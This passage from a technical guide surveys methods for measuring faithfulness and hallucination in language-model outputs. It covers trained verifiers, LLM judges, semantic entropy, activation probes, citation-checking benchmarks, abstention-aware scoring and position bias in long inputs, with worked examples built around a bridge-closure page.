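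Comparing sentences works well when the evidence fits in one source sentence and the error fits in one summary sentence, as with "closed on Tuesday". It fails when a correct claim combines two source sentences, or when an error lies in the relation between two summary sentences. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* notes that models trained on standard entailment datasets transferred poorly to summaries, and later researchers turned to data from fact verification.

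### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier takes a source passage and a claim and returns the probability that the passage supports the claim. Its design can be similar to an entailment model's, but its training data comes from tasks that resemble checking generated text. AlignScore, from 2023, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks.

*MiniCheck* (2024) replaced that large collection with synthetic data containing realistic factual errors written by GPT-4. Training on this data taught the verifier to check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. The resulting 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

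More recent verifiers reason before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter verifier that reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 human-labelled datasets. Without the reasoning, a version of the verifier reached 57.5%. Si and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter verifier that also explains its verdicts. During training, an explanation earned a reward if it helped a weaker model reach the correct label. Checking 1,200 claims with this verifier cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2, which was about as accurate.

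A trained verifier may miss errors unlike those in its training data. FactCC, an early example, was trained on four types of artificial error. Pagnoni and colleagues found almost no correlation between its scores and errors in coreference or in the links between statements, and concluded that training needed more than simple pronoun swaps. On news summaries, FactCC and another entailment metric also did better on the output of older summarizers than on that of newer, pretrained ones. The artificial errors were probably more like those of the older systems. A current verifier could likewise become less reliable as the models it checks improve.

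### LLM judges and detectors that mark the faulty words

An LLM judge needs no special training. RAGAS, a widely used set of metrics for systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a model to break an answer into statements and decide whether the documents support each one. The score is the share of statements that are supported. FineSurE, from 2024, uses a model to classify any error in each summary sentence and separately check which key facts the summary covers, so it can also detect omissions.

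A judge that reads the full source and summary can in principle detect every type of error in the table. But it may also rely on facts from outside the source. If it learned in training that the bridge dates from 1931, it may accept that date even though the page does not mention it. *PremiseCheck* tells its judge to rely only on the evidence text, but an instruction cannot remove what the judge learned in training. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) adds that a judge can hallucinate just like the model it checks.

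*HalluPeer* (2026) compares a trained detector with a prompted judge on 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations. The detector, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, flagged all 20 but also 22.1% of the other reviews, so a person would have to read 272. The prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 17 of the 20 and only 0.3% of the others, leaving about 20 to read. The paper recommends using the fine-tuned model as a first filter, followed by a person or a stronger model.

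Some detectors mark the faulty words instead of returning one verdict for the whole response. The detector in *LettuceDetect* (2025) labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. In the bridge summary, it should mark only "built in 1931", which shows an editor what to remove. Token-level detection is still unusual. *RAGognizer* (2026) lists nine detectors that need no access to the generating model's internals, and only two work at the token level.

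*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses the generating model's internals. The method assumes that the retrieved documents influence a supported token more strongly than an invented one. The documents can also influence a token indirectly, through earlier output tokens, so the method tracks this influence too. A final step smooths the labels, because errors usually cover several neighbouring words. The method requires more access to the model than a commercial interface provides.

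Marking individual words as errors works poorly when the error is an omission. For example, "Repairs will take six weeks" omits that this is only what the council expects, but no single word in the sentence is clearly wrong.

*SIRIN* (2026) compared several of these approaches on RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled responses generated from source documents. It measured how often a detector gives a hallucinated response a higher risk score than a clean one, where chance is 50%. On summaries, a fine-tuned judge with four billion parameters scored 91.8%. The same model scored 64.2% without fine-tuning, GPT-5.4-mini scored 82.0%, and a small classifier that reads internal states scored 82.8%. Fine-tuning therefore mattered more than model size in this test, though its advantage may shrink on text unlike the training data.

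### The strongest verifiers in 2026

The usual benchmark for verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 test claims. Hobbs and Hinson list the best systems as of November 2026, and the table below gives each system's balanced accuracy in percent. The last row, from *HalluGuard* (2025), shows an older verifier for comparison.

| System | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries | RAGTruth | Expert questions |
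|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 87.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 89.0 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 89.2 | 60.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 65.5 | 84.0 | 59.2 |

The five systems below GauntletScore are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. GauntletScore, a commercial product, combines two decision models with a general frontier model. The frontier model checks a claim unless both decision models give a high probability that the source supports it. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three models agree.

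The top scores are too close to identify a winner, since GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone, with a single instruction, scored 79.6% and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

Even the best average is only about two points above that of MiniCheck-7B. Faulty labels may partly explain this small gap. Si and colleagues cite an audit of LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark, HoVer, that found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. On a cleaned version, Si and colleagues' verifier had a macro-F1 score of 86.4 and GPT-5.2 had 86.1. The table uses a different measure, so its numbers are not comparable with these.

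The average also does not show how many unsupported claims get through. GauntletScore detected 77.2% of unsupported claims, with a false alarm rate of 18.1%. One of its decision models alone detected 66.6%, missing a third of them, with a false alarm rate of 10.9%. Systems with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, as *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found for a decision model and a frontier judge. In that case, a second checker is useful even if it is no more accurate than the first.

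### Long documents

The bridge page is short enough for any verifier to read in full. The documents in Mujahid and colleagues' study were much longer, averaging about 5,200 tokens for science-fiction stories, 14,400 for court judgments and 16,300 for collections of scientific papers. A tester can give the verifier the whole document, split it into fixed chunks, or retrieve a few passages for each claim.

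A verifier given the whole document can combine distant passages and account for later corrections. MiniCheck-7B accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for the average document in all three collections. But the verifier has to process the full text for every claim, unless the system checks several at once or reuses earlier computation. Accuracy may also fall as sources get longer. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, one decision model's balanced accuracy was 80.2% for sources under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets differed between the two groups, so length may not be the only cause.

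A verifier that accepts only short inputs can check a claim against a whole document if the document is split into fixed-size chunks. The system scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. A chunk boundary can separate two sentences that support the claim only together, though overlapping chunks partly prevent this. Using more chunks also raises the chance of a mistaken high score. If a verifier wrongly accepted an unsupported claim on 1% of chunks, independently each time, it would accept the claim at least once in a 50-chunk document with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

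Retrieval reduces the number of comparisons. Mujahid and colleagues select the K source sentences most similar to the claim and add w neighbouring sentences on each side. Suppose a page reads: "The council has inspected the bridge. It expects repairs to take six weeks." If only the second sentence is selected, w must be at least 1 for the passage to show that "It" refers to the council.

If retrieval misses the sentence that supports a claim, the claim will look unsupported however good the verifier is. An incorrect claim can also pass the check if retrieval finds a sentence that supports it but misses a correction elsewhere in the document.

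The size of the window affects some metrics much more than others. For summaries of court judgments, widening the window from w = 0 to w = 2 raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.64 for AlignScore and from 0.47 to 0.60 for MiniCheck, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 for the trained version of SummaC. A threshold of 0.5 would reject a typical AlignScore result with the narrow window and accept it with the wide one, so testers need to set the threshold for each window size. The higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, because the test used only the datasets' original summaries and did not measure whether scores for unsupported claims would rise as much.

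The evidence for a general claim such as "The closure has disrupted daily life across the town" may be spread over a long report, so no window around a single sentence is enough to check it. Mujahid and colleagues identified such claims by their average similarity to all the sentences in the source. As this similarity rose, scores tended to fall for court judgments and stories but often rose for the scientific papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

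### What counts as unsupported

A metric's score also depends on which statements it treats as claims and how much inference it allows. Si and colleagues call a claim faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document. Readers could still disagree about whether "Repairs will cost about £67,000 a week" is faithful. The weekly figure does not appear on the page, but it can be calculated from the £400,000 and six weeks given there.

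The pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) showed how much this choice can matter. Two models answered three-part questions from short reference texts, many of which covered only some of the parts. A good answer used the text for the parts it covered and made no claims about the others. Mohammadi read 20 of the answers and judged five free of unsupported claims. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, and no threshold separated the five clean answers from the other 15. It counted as unsupported everything the text did not state, including advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information".

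Suppose a resident asks a model how long the bridge repairs will take, what they will cost per week, and whether Mill Lane has parking. The model replies, "The council expects repairs to take six weeks. That is about £67,000 a week. I don't have information about parking. Check with the council before you travel." If only statements found on the source page count as supported, one of the four sentences is supported and the score is 0.25. If the tester also accepts arithmetic based on the page's figures and excludes the sentences about missing information and checking with the council, both remaining claims are supported and the score is 1.

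Mohammadi does not consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether an answer stays within its context. But the metric is unsuitable when the context is incomplete and the model should say so. A team that chose models by this score would favour models that admit such gaps less often.

The pilot's own LLM judge used different rules. Advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact, and a paraphrase is acceptable if it keeps the meaning. Any unsupported addition counts as an added claim, even if it is true. This includes strengthening the text, such as changing "may" to "will". An earlier version of this judge agreed with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20 answers, compared with 15 for RAGAS.

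Some cases remained difficult even with detailed rules. When Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of later answers under the final rules, the judge gave the same label for only 20. Many of the disagreements were over answers that slightly strengthened the source's wording, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The measured rate of added claims also depended on the judge. When the models were told to use only the reference text, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge found added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same answers. The pilot was small and had one human labeller, who also wrote the rules.

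Stricter rules can also reject good text. On a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, while one of its decision models alone accepted 88%. In a sample of the system's errors, Hobbs and Hinson found that it often rejected fair paraphrases or withheld approval because a trivial detail was missing.

The tester therefore needs to settle these cases before scoring, preferably with examples based on the documents being tested. For the bridge page, an example is "Repairs will take six weeks". A lenient rule accepts this sentence because the duration is right, while a strict rule rejects it because the council only expects the repairs to take that long.

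## Checking generated text when there is no source document

A resident might ask a model "What year does the Harrow Street bridge date from?" without giving it a document. The answer has to be factual, but a tester has no source text to check it against. The tester can search for evidence, ask the model the same question repeatedly, or examine the model's internal activations as it answers. Only the search brings in outside information, so the other two methods can show that an answer is risky but not what the right answer is.

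### Searching for evidence on each claim

FActScore, a metric from 2023, splits a generated text such as a biography into atomic claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Wikipedia covers famous people better than municipal bridges, so a true claim about a bridge's age could be counted as unsupported only because no article gives the age.

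SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, uses Google Search instead. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model extracts self-contained claims from the response and writes a search query for each one. It uses the results to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. For the bridge, the first query might return the engineer's name, and the second could combine that name with "1931".

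SAFE reads only the snippets on the results page. If the date of the bridge appears in a table halfway down a council report, the snippet may omit it and SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. SAFE can also accept a false claim because of an ambiguous snippet, such as "Harrow Street … 1931" from a page that might be about a tram line rather than the bridge.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests models in conversation and uses a judge that opens the cited sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

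To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based subjects and sampled five claims per response, for up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. The judge checks a claim in these steps:

1. A planning model searches the web up to five times and stops once it has enough evidence.
2. The judge opens the most promising web pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
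3. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether that source supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. In one example, a response correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a question-answering benchmark, but said the benchmark's questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have passed this claim.

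The rule also counts a true claim as a hallucination if its citation has the wrong year. HalluHard therefore measures whether citations support claims, which is closer to faithfulness than to factuality. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge evaluates each answer as a whole and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

The table gives hallucination rates in percent for two models from late 2025.

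| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Web search lowered both averages but raised GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming. The averages also combine different units. Programming is scored by whole response, where a single error fails the response, while the other subjects are scored by claim.

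Search eliminated a larger share of faulty references than of unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share that the cited source did not support from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the PDF format kept the models from opening many papers. Claude had fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2, possibly because it cited encyclopedic sources more often.

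These rates depend heavily on the questions and on the strict rule. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, an earlier benchmark that uses SAFE, even without web browsing. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard, so neither number is a general hallucination rate for the model.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two people labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions, and in 92.5% of cases they agreed on whether the source supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE matched it in 81.8%. The difference is only about seven claims, so it is weak evidence that reading full texts improves the verdicts.

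Hallucination rates rose in later turns for the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since models generate each response from the whole conversation. Between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model, so direct repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones such as fixing a single function. A tester could separate the effect of the turn from that of the question by asking the same question in the first turn of some conversations and the third turn of others. Measuring errors late in a single long output requires a different test.

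### Measuring disagreement between answers

A model with no settled answer to a question tends to answer differently each time. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, uses this tendency to check a text without outside evidence. The model generates several more versions of the text with random sampling, and a checker compares each original sentence with every new version. If the checker is an entailment model, a sentence s has the following score against versions S₁ to Sₙ:

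score(s) = [P(Sₙ contradicts s) + … + P(S₁ contradicts s)] / n.

A sentence that most of the other versions contradict scores close to 1.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement over a whole question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) divides the calculation into three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other. "1931" and "It dates from 1931" therefore go together. In the simplest version, which Cherif uses, the probability pₖ of a cluster is its share of the answers, and the entropy of K clusters is

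H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge ten times. Seven answers give 1931, two give 1913 and one gives 1948. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Cherif divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.35. The tester then chooses a threshold and flags questions that score above it.

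The entropy is 0.80 whether the resident received the answer 1931 or 1948, because it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately by comparing it with the ten samples. The answer 1931 conflicts with three of them and scores about 0.3, while 1948 conflicts with nine and scores about 0.9.

The result also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If five answers say "1931" and five say "the early 1930s", all ten can be correct. But "the early 1930s" does not entail "1931", so a strict entailment test makes two clusters and the entropy is 0.69. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, with a threshold of 0.75. That might merge "1931" with "the early 1930s", but also with "1913". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, keeps the entailment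 test but uses a different entailment model from some earlier work. Some versions also weight each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes. Two results labelled "semantic entropy" may therefore come from different detectors.

Sampling several answers and comparing them takes a lot of computation. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking entailment in both directions takes up to 90 model calls. Fewer samples need less computation but can miss disagreement. Even ten samples have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing an answer that the model gives 10% of the time. The paper uses a Bayesian method to estimate the entropy from fewer samples.

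A more serious problem is a falsehood that the model repeats every time, which *Too Consistent to Detect* defines as a self-consistent error. Suppose the training data included a local history page that reversed two digits, and the model answers 1913 in all ten samples. The answers form one cluster with probability 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would have the same entropy. Low entropy therefore shows only that the answers agree, although Cherif interprets it as a sign of factual grounding.

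More random sampling might produce other years, but it could also change correct answers, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that aggressive sampling adds computation and instability. High entropy is a good reason to check an answer, but low entropy doesn't make checking unnecessary. A search could expose the error, unless it returned the same faulty page.

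### Training a probe on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers, or activations, and estimates whether the answer is a hallucination. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula for a linear probe:

P(hallucinated) = σ(w · u).

Here u is the hidden state at one layer and one token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (1.5, 1), and the weights were (2, −1), the total would be 2 and the estimated probability 0.88. Training the probe changes only w, not the language model.

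The tester chooses which token to probe. A token just before the answer begins gives a risk estimate from the question alone, so a system could decline without generating anything. A token near the end also reflects what the model wrote. Either way, the probe doesn't require sampling ten answers, but like *CORTEX* it needs access to the model's internals.

Most probes need labelled examples, which means collecting questions, running the model on them and marking each answer as hallucinated or not. The answers should come from the model that the probe will monitor, because another model has different activations and makes different mistakes. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists SAPLMA and ITI among the methods that need labels, and CCS and HaloScope among those that do not.

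*Semantic Entropy Probes* replaces human labels with semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers to each training question. The probe is then trained to predict that entropy from the hidden state. This makes labels easier to produce, but the probe has the same weakness as semantic entropy. Even if it predicted entropy perfectly, it would rate the repeated answer 1913 as safe.

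Probes can look very accurate on benchmarks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared them with sampling methods on 12 pairings of model and dataset. It used AUROC, which measures how often a detector ranks a hallucinated answer as riskier than a correct one (chance is 0.5). The best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 in every pairing. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, no sampling method scored above 0.633, which is low for this approach, so the probes' advantage may partly reflect weak sampling baselines. The researchers also appear to have trained and tested each probe on the same dataset.

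Detectors transfer much less well to new subjects. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested linear probes and more elaborate detectors on data unlike their training data. Both performed close to chance, even when the new task was similar question answering. On the original datasets, the linear probes often matched or beat the elaborate detectors. The researchers concluded that detectors pick up cues specific to a dataset. If most wrong answers in the training set concerned obscure athletes, for example, a probe might learn to recognize questions about sport. A council that wanted to use a probe trained on trivia would first need to test it on labelled questions from its own residents.

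### How word overlap inflated the results

Researchers need correctness labels to train and evaluate a detector, and many have produced them by measuring word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the most common measure, ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, then doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in both texts. Researchers typically count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

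If the reference is "1931", the correct answer "The Harrow Street bridge dates from 1931" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.25 and counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "It dates from 1931", the false answer "It dates from 1913" scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75 and counts as correct. Long answers to short questions are especially likely to be counted as hallucinations, so a detector that gives higher risk scores to longer answers can look accurate without detecting falsehoods.

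The researchers compared ROUGE-L with an LLM judge on 200 answers that three people had labelled. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. But people agreed that an answer was wrong for only 40% of those ROUGE-L flagged, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the 40% and 74% are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

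The researchers then evaluated the same detectors with each set of labels. The table shows average AUROC over three question-answering datasets for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, LLM judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
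| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were to the model, while EigenScore and effective rank measure how varied the model's internal representations are. Semantic entropy was the best of these detectors for both models when the labels came from the judge, but for neither when they came from word overlap. A team that relied on the older word-overlap labels could have chosen the wrong detector.

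The largest drop was in the score for perplexity on one dataset with Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%.

Even with better labels, simple measures based on answer length often matched or beat more complex detectors. Length may carry some information, since a model might write more when it has no clear answer. But a new detector should at least outperform a word count on the same labels. Adding short example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels for most detectors, probably because the model's answers were then closer in format to the references.

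The judge wrongly labels refusals as hallucinations. A detector is therefore scored as correct when it flags "I don't know when the bridge opened", even though that sentence makes no false claim about the bridge.

### Counting the questions a model declines

A model abstains when it outputs a refusal or a statement such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. A system can also abstain by withholding the model's answer, for example whenever semantic entropy exceeds a threshold. Abstaining prevents some errors but also loses some correct answers, so an error rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many questions received an answer.

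These invented results come from two models that each received 100 questions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 28 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 12 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |
| Errors per question | 20% | 12% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 20% | 30% |

Model D makes fewer errors per question than model C because it declines so often, but when it does answer, it is wrong more often. Errors per question measure how many false answers a given number of questions will produce, while errors per attempt measure how far a reader can trust an answer the model has given. Fan and colleagues' citation-based rates are per attempt, since their judge leaves out statements of uncertainty. Their fixed sample of five claims per response also gives a model no credit for more correct detail.

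Scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and a declined answer both score zero. A net score instead adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, with declining still scored as zero. A guess with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were four points, as it might be in a medical setting, p would have to exceed 80%.

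AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a net score of this kind, ranging from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reported the following results for two models. The error rates marked "about" are calculated from the published figures, and the rate per attempt leaves out partial answers.

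| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 63% |
| Errors per question | about 8% | about 19% |
| Errors per attempted answer | about 13% | about 23% |
| Published "hallucination rate" | 15% | 51% |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |

The models' net scores are almost equal, but over 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra would give about 13 more correct answers and 11 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

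The published "hallucination rate" uses a third denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the invented example, model C's rate would be 20/20, or 100%, and model D's 12/72, or 17%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, currently leads version 1.1 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it does not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. It seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it may still answer few questions correctly. Scores from different versions are not comparable, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too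 easy. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new version, compared with 15% before.

The choice of questions also affects how often a model abstains. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and struggled more with the obscure real items. The researchers suggest that real items leave traces in the training data that encourage a guess. A test that used only invented items would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with obscure facts.

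## Testing whether the position of information in the input changes the output

The test on the bridge page compared two orders of three short updates. In a longer input, a fact could appear in many places, so the usual experiment tries several of them. The tester takes a question and a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer. The tester puts that document first, then a quarter of the way down, then in the middle, and so on, and keeps everything else the same. After running the model on hundreds of questions, the tester calculates its accuracy for each position. If position has no effect, a plot of accuracy against position is flat apart from chance variation.

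*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models' accuracy depended on where the relevant information appeared in the input. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes the two tasks used, which were answering factual questions from a set of documents and looking up the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs. Accuracy was often highest when the relevant item was at the beginning or end of the input and fell significantly when it was in the middle, even in models designed for long inputs. The lookup task requires no interpretation of prose, so difficulty understanding the text cannot explain the drop on that task.

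Two numbers summarize such a curve: the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, and the accuracy at the worst position, which is what a user can rely on when the answer might be anywhere in the input. A tester needs both because lowering accuracy at the two ends to the level of the middle would close the gap without improving accuracy at any position.

A curve can be flat even when individual answers are unstable, because the averages do not change if as many answers improve as get worse. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-3B the same inputs in eight random orders, and the model answered a large share of the questions correctly in some orders but not in others.

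### Results for recent models

The original experiment used models from 2023, and GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle of the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They placed the answer document at positions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 among 20 documents and asked 500 questions in each language. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of their eight models with extended reasoning switched off.

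| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The gaps are much smaller than in 2023, and some may be mostly noise. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. If one question in ten were a coin toss at every position, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points. But most of the models still had a U-shaped curve, and chance would not produce the same shape so consistently.

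The curves for the two DeepSeek models became even flatter when the models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of these, the model without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it did not cite the most relevant document. They found no clear explanation for the rest.

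The setup probably overstates how well all the models perform, because the other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset. A search engine returns documents on the same subject as the question, which are easier to confuse with the right one.

### Input order and the content of a summary

A short answer depends on one passage, while a summary draws on the whole input. The order of the passages can therefore change what a summary emphasizes without making any statement in it wrong.

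*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested whether the order of news articles about abortion changes a model's summary of them. Each of 40 sets contained one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one neutral article, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash received each set in all six possible orders and wrote a neutral summary of 150 to 220 words for each order, 240 in total. Ma then measured how closely each summary resembled each of its three source articles.

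Summaries were closer to whichever article came first. On BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, an article scored between 0.021 and 0.038 higher in first place than in second or third, and scores in second and third place did not differ. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposing ones. Every article appeared in every position equally often, so differences between the articles cannot explain the result. The effect is modest, but it gives whoever orders the articles on a contested subject some influence over a supposedly neutral overview.

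Two other measures, ROUGE-L (which counts shared word sequences) and the entailment metric SummaC, showed no significant effect. The SummaC result is weak evidence about faithfulness because Ma compared the whole summary with one article at a time and averaged the scores over chunks of that article. A faithful summary of three articles scores poorly this way, since two-thirds of it may concern the other two.

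### Separating coverage from faithfulness

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, show why testers must separate faithfulness from coverage, which is how much a summary draws on each document. In their example, five documents have no content in common, and each fully supports a different sentence of a five-sentence summary. Scoring the summary against any single document gives 20%, although the summary contains no errors. If four sentences instead came from the first document and one from the last, the scores would be 80%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 20%. The summary would still contain no errors, but because it ignored the three middle documents, its faithfulness would appear to collapse in the middle.

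The solution is to work out which document each sentence is about. A verifier scores each sentence against every document, and we assign the sentence to the document with the highest score. We keep only that score, just as we keep only the best passage's score for a claim. Here are invented scores for a four-sentence summary of three documents.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
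| Sentence 1 | **0.96** | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sentence 2 | **0.94** | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.03 | **0.30** | 0.07 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.95** |
| Average of the column (coverage) | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Average of the best scores (faithfulness) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Document 3 gets less space than document 1, but the summary reports it accurately. Document 2 gets little space and the summary misreports it.

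The method is less reliable for unsupported sentences, which matter most. For example, "The bridge dates from 1931" would score close to zero against every document, so small random differences would decide which position it was attributed to. A document left out of the summary gets no faithfulness score. When documents overlap, several may support the same sentence. Wan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SuperPAL, a model trained to match summary sentences to source sentences. The two methods' results had a rank correlation of 0.74 and gave curves of the same shape.

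### The accuracy of the metric, and its own sensitivity to order

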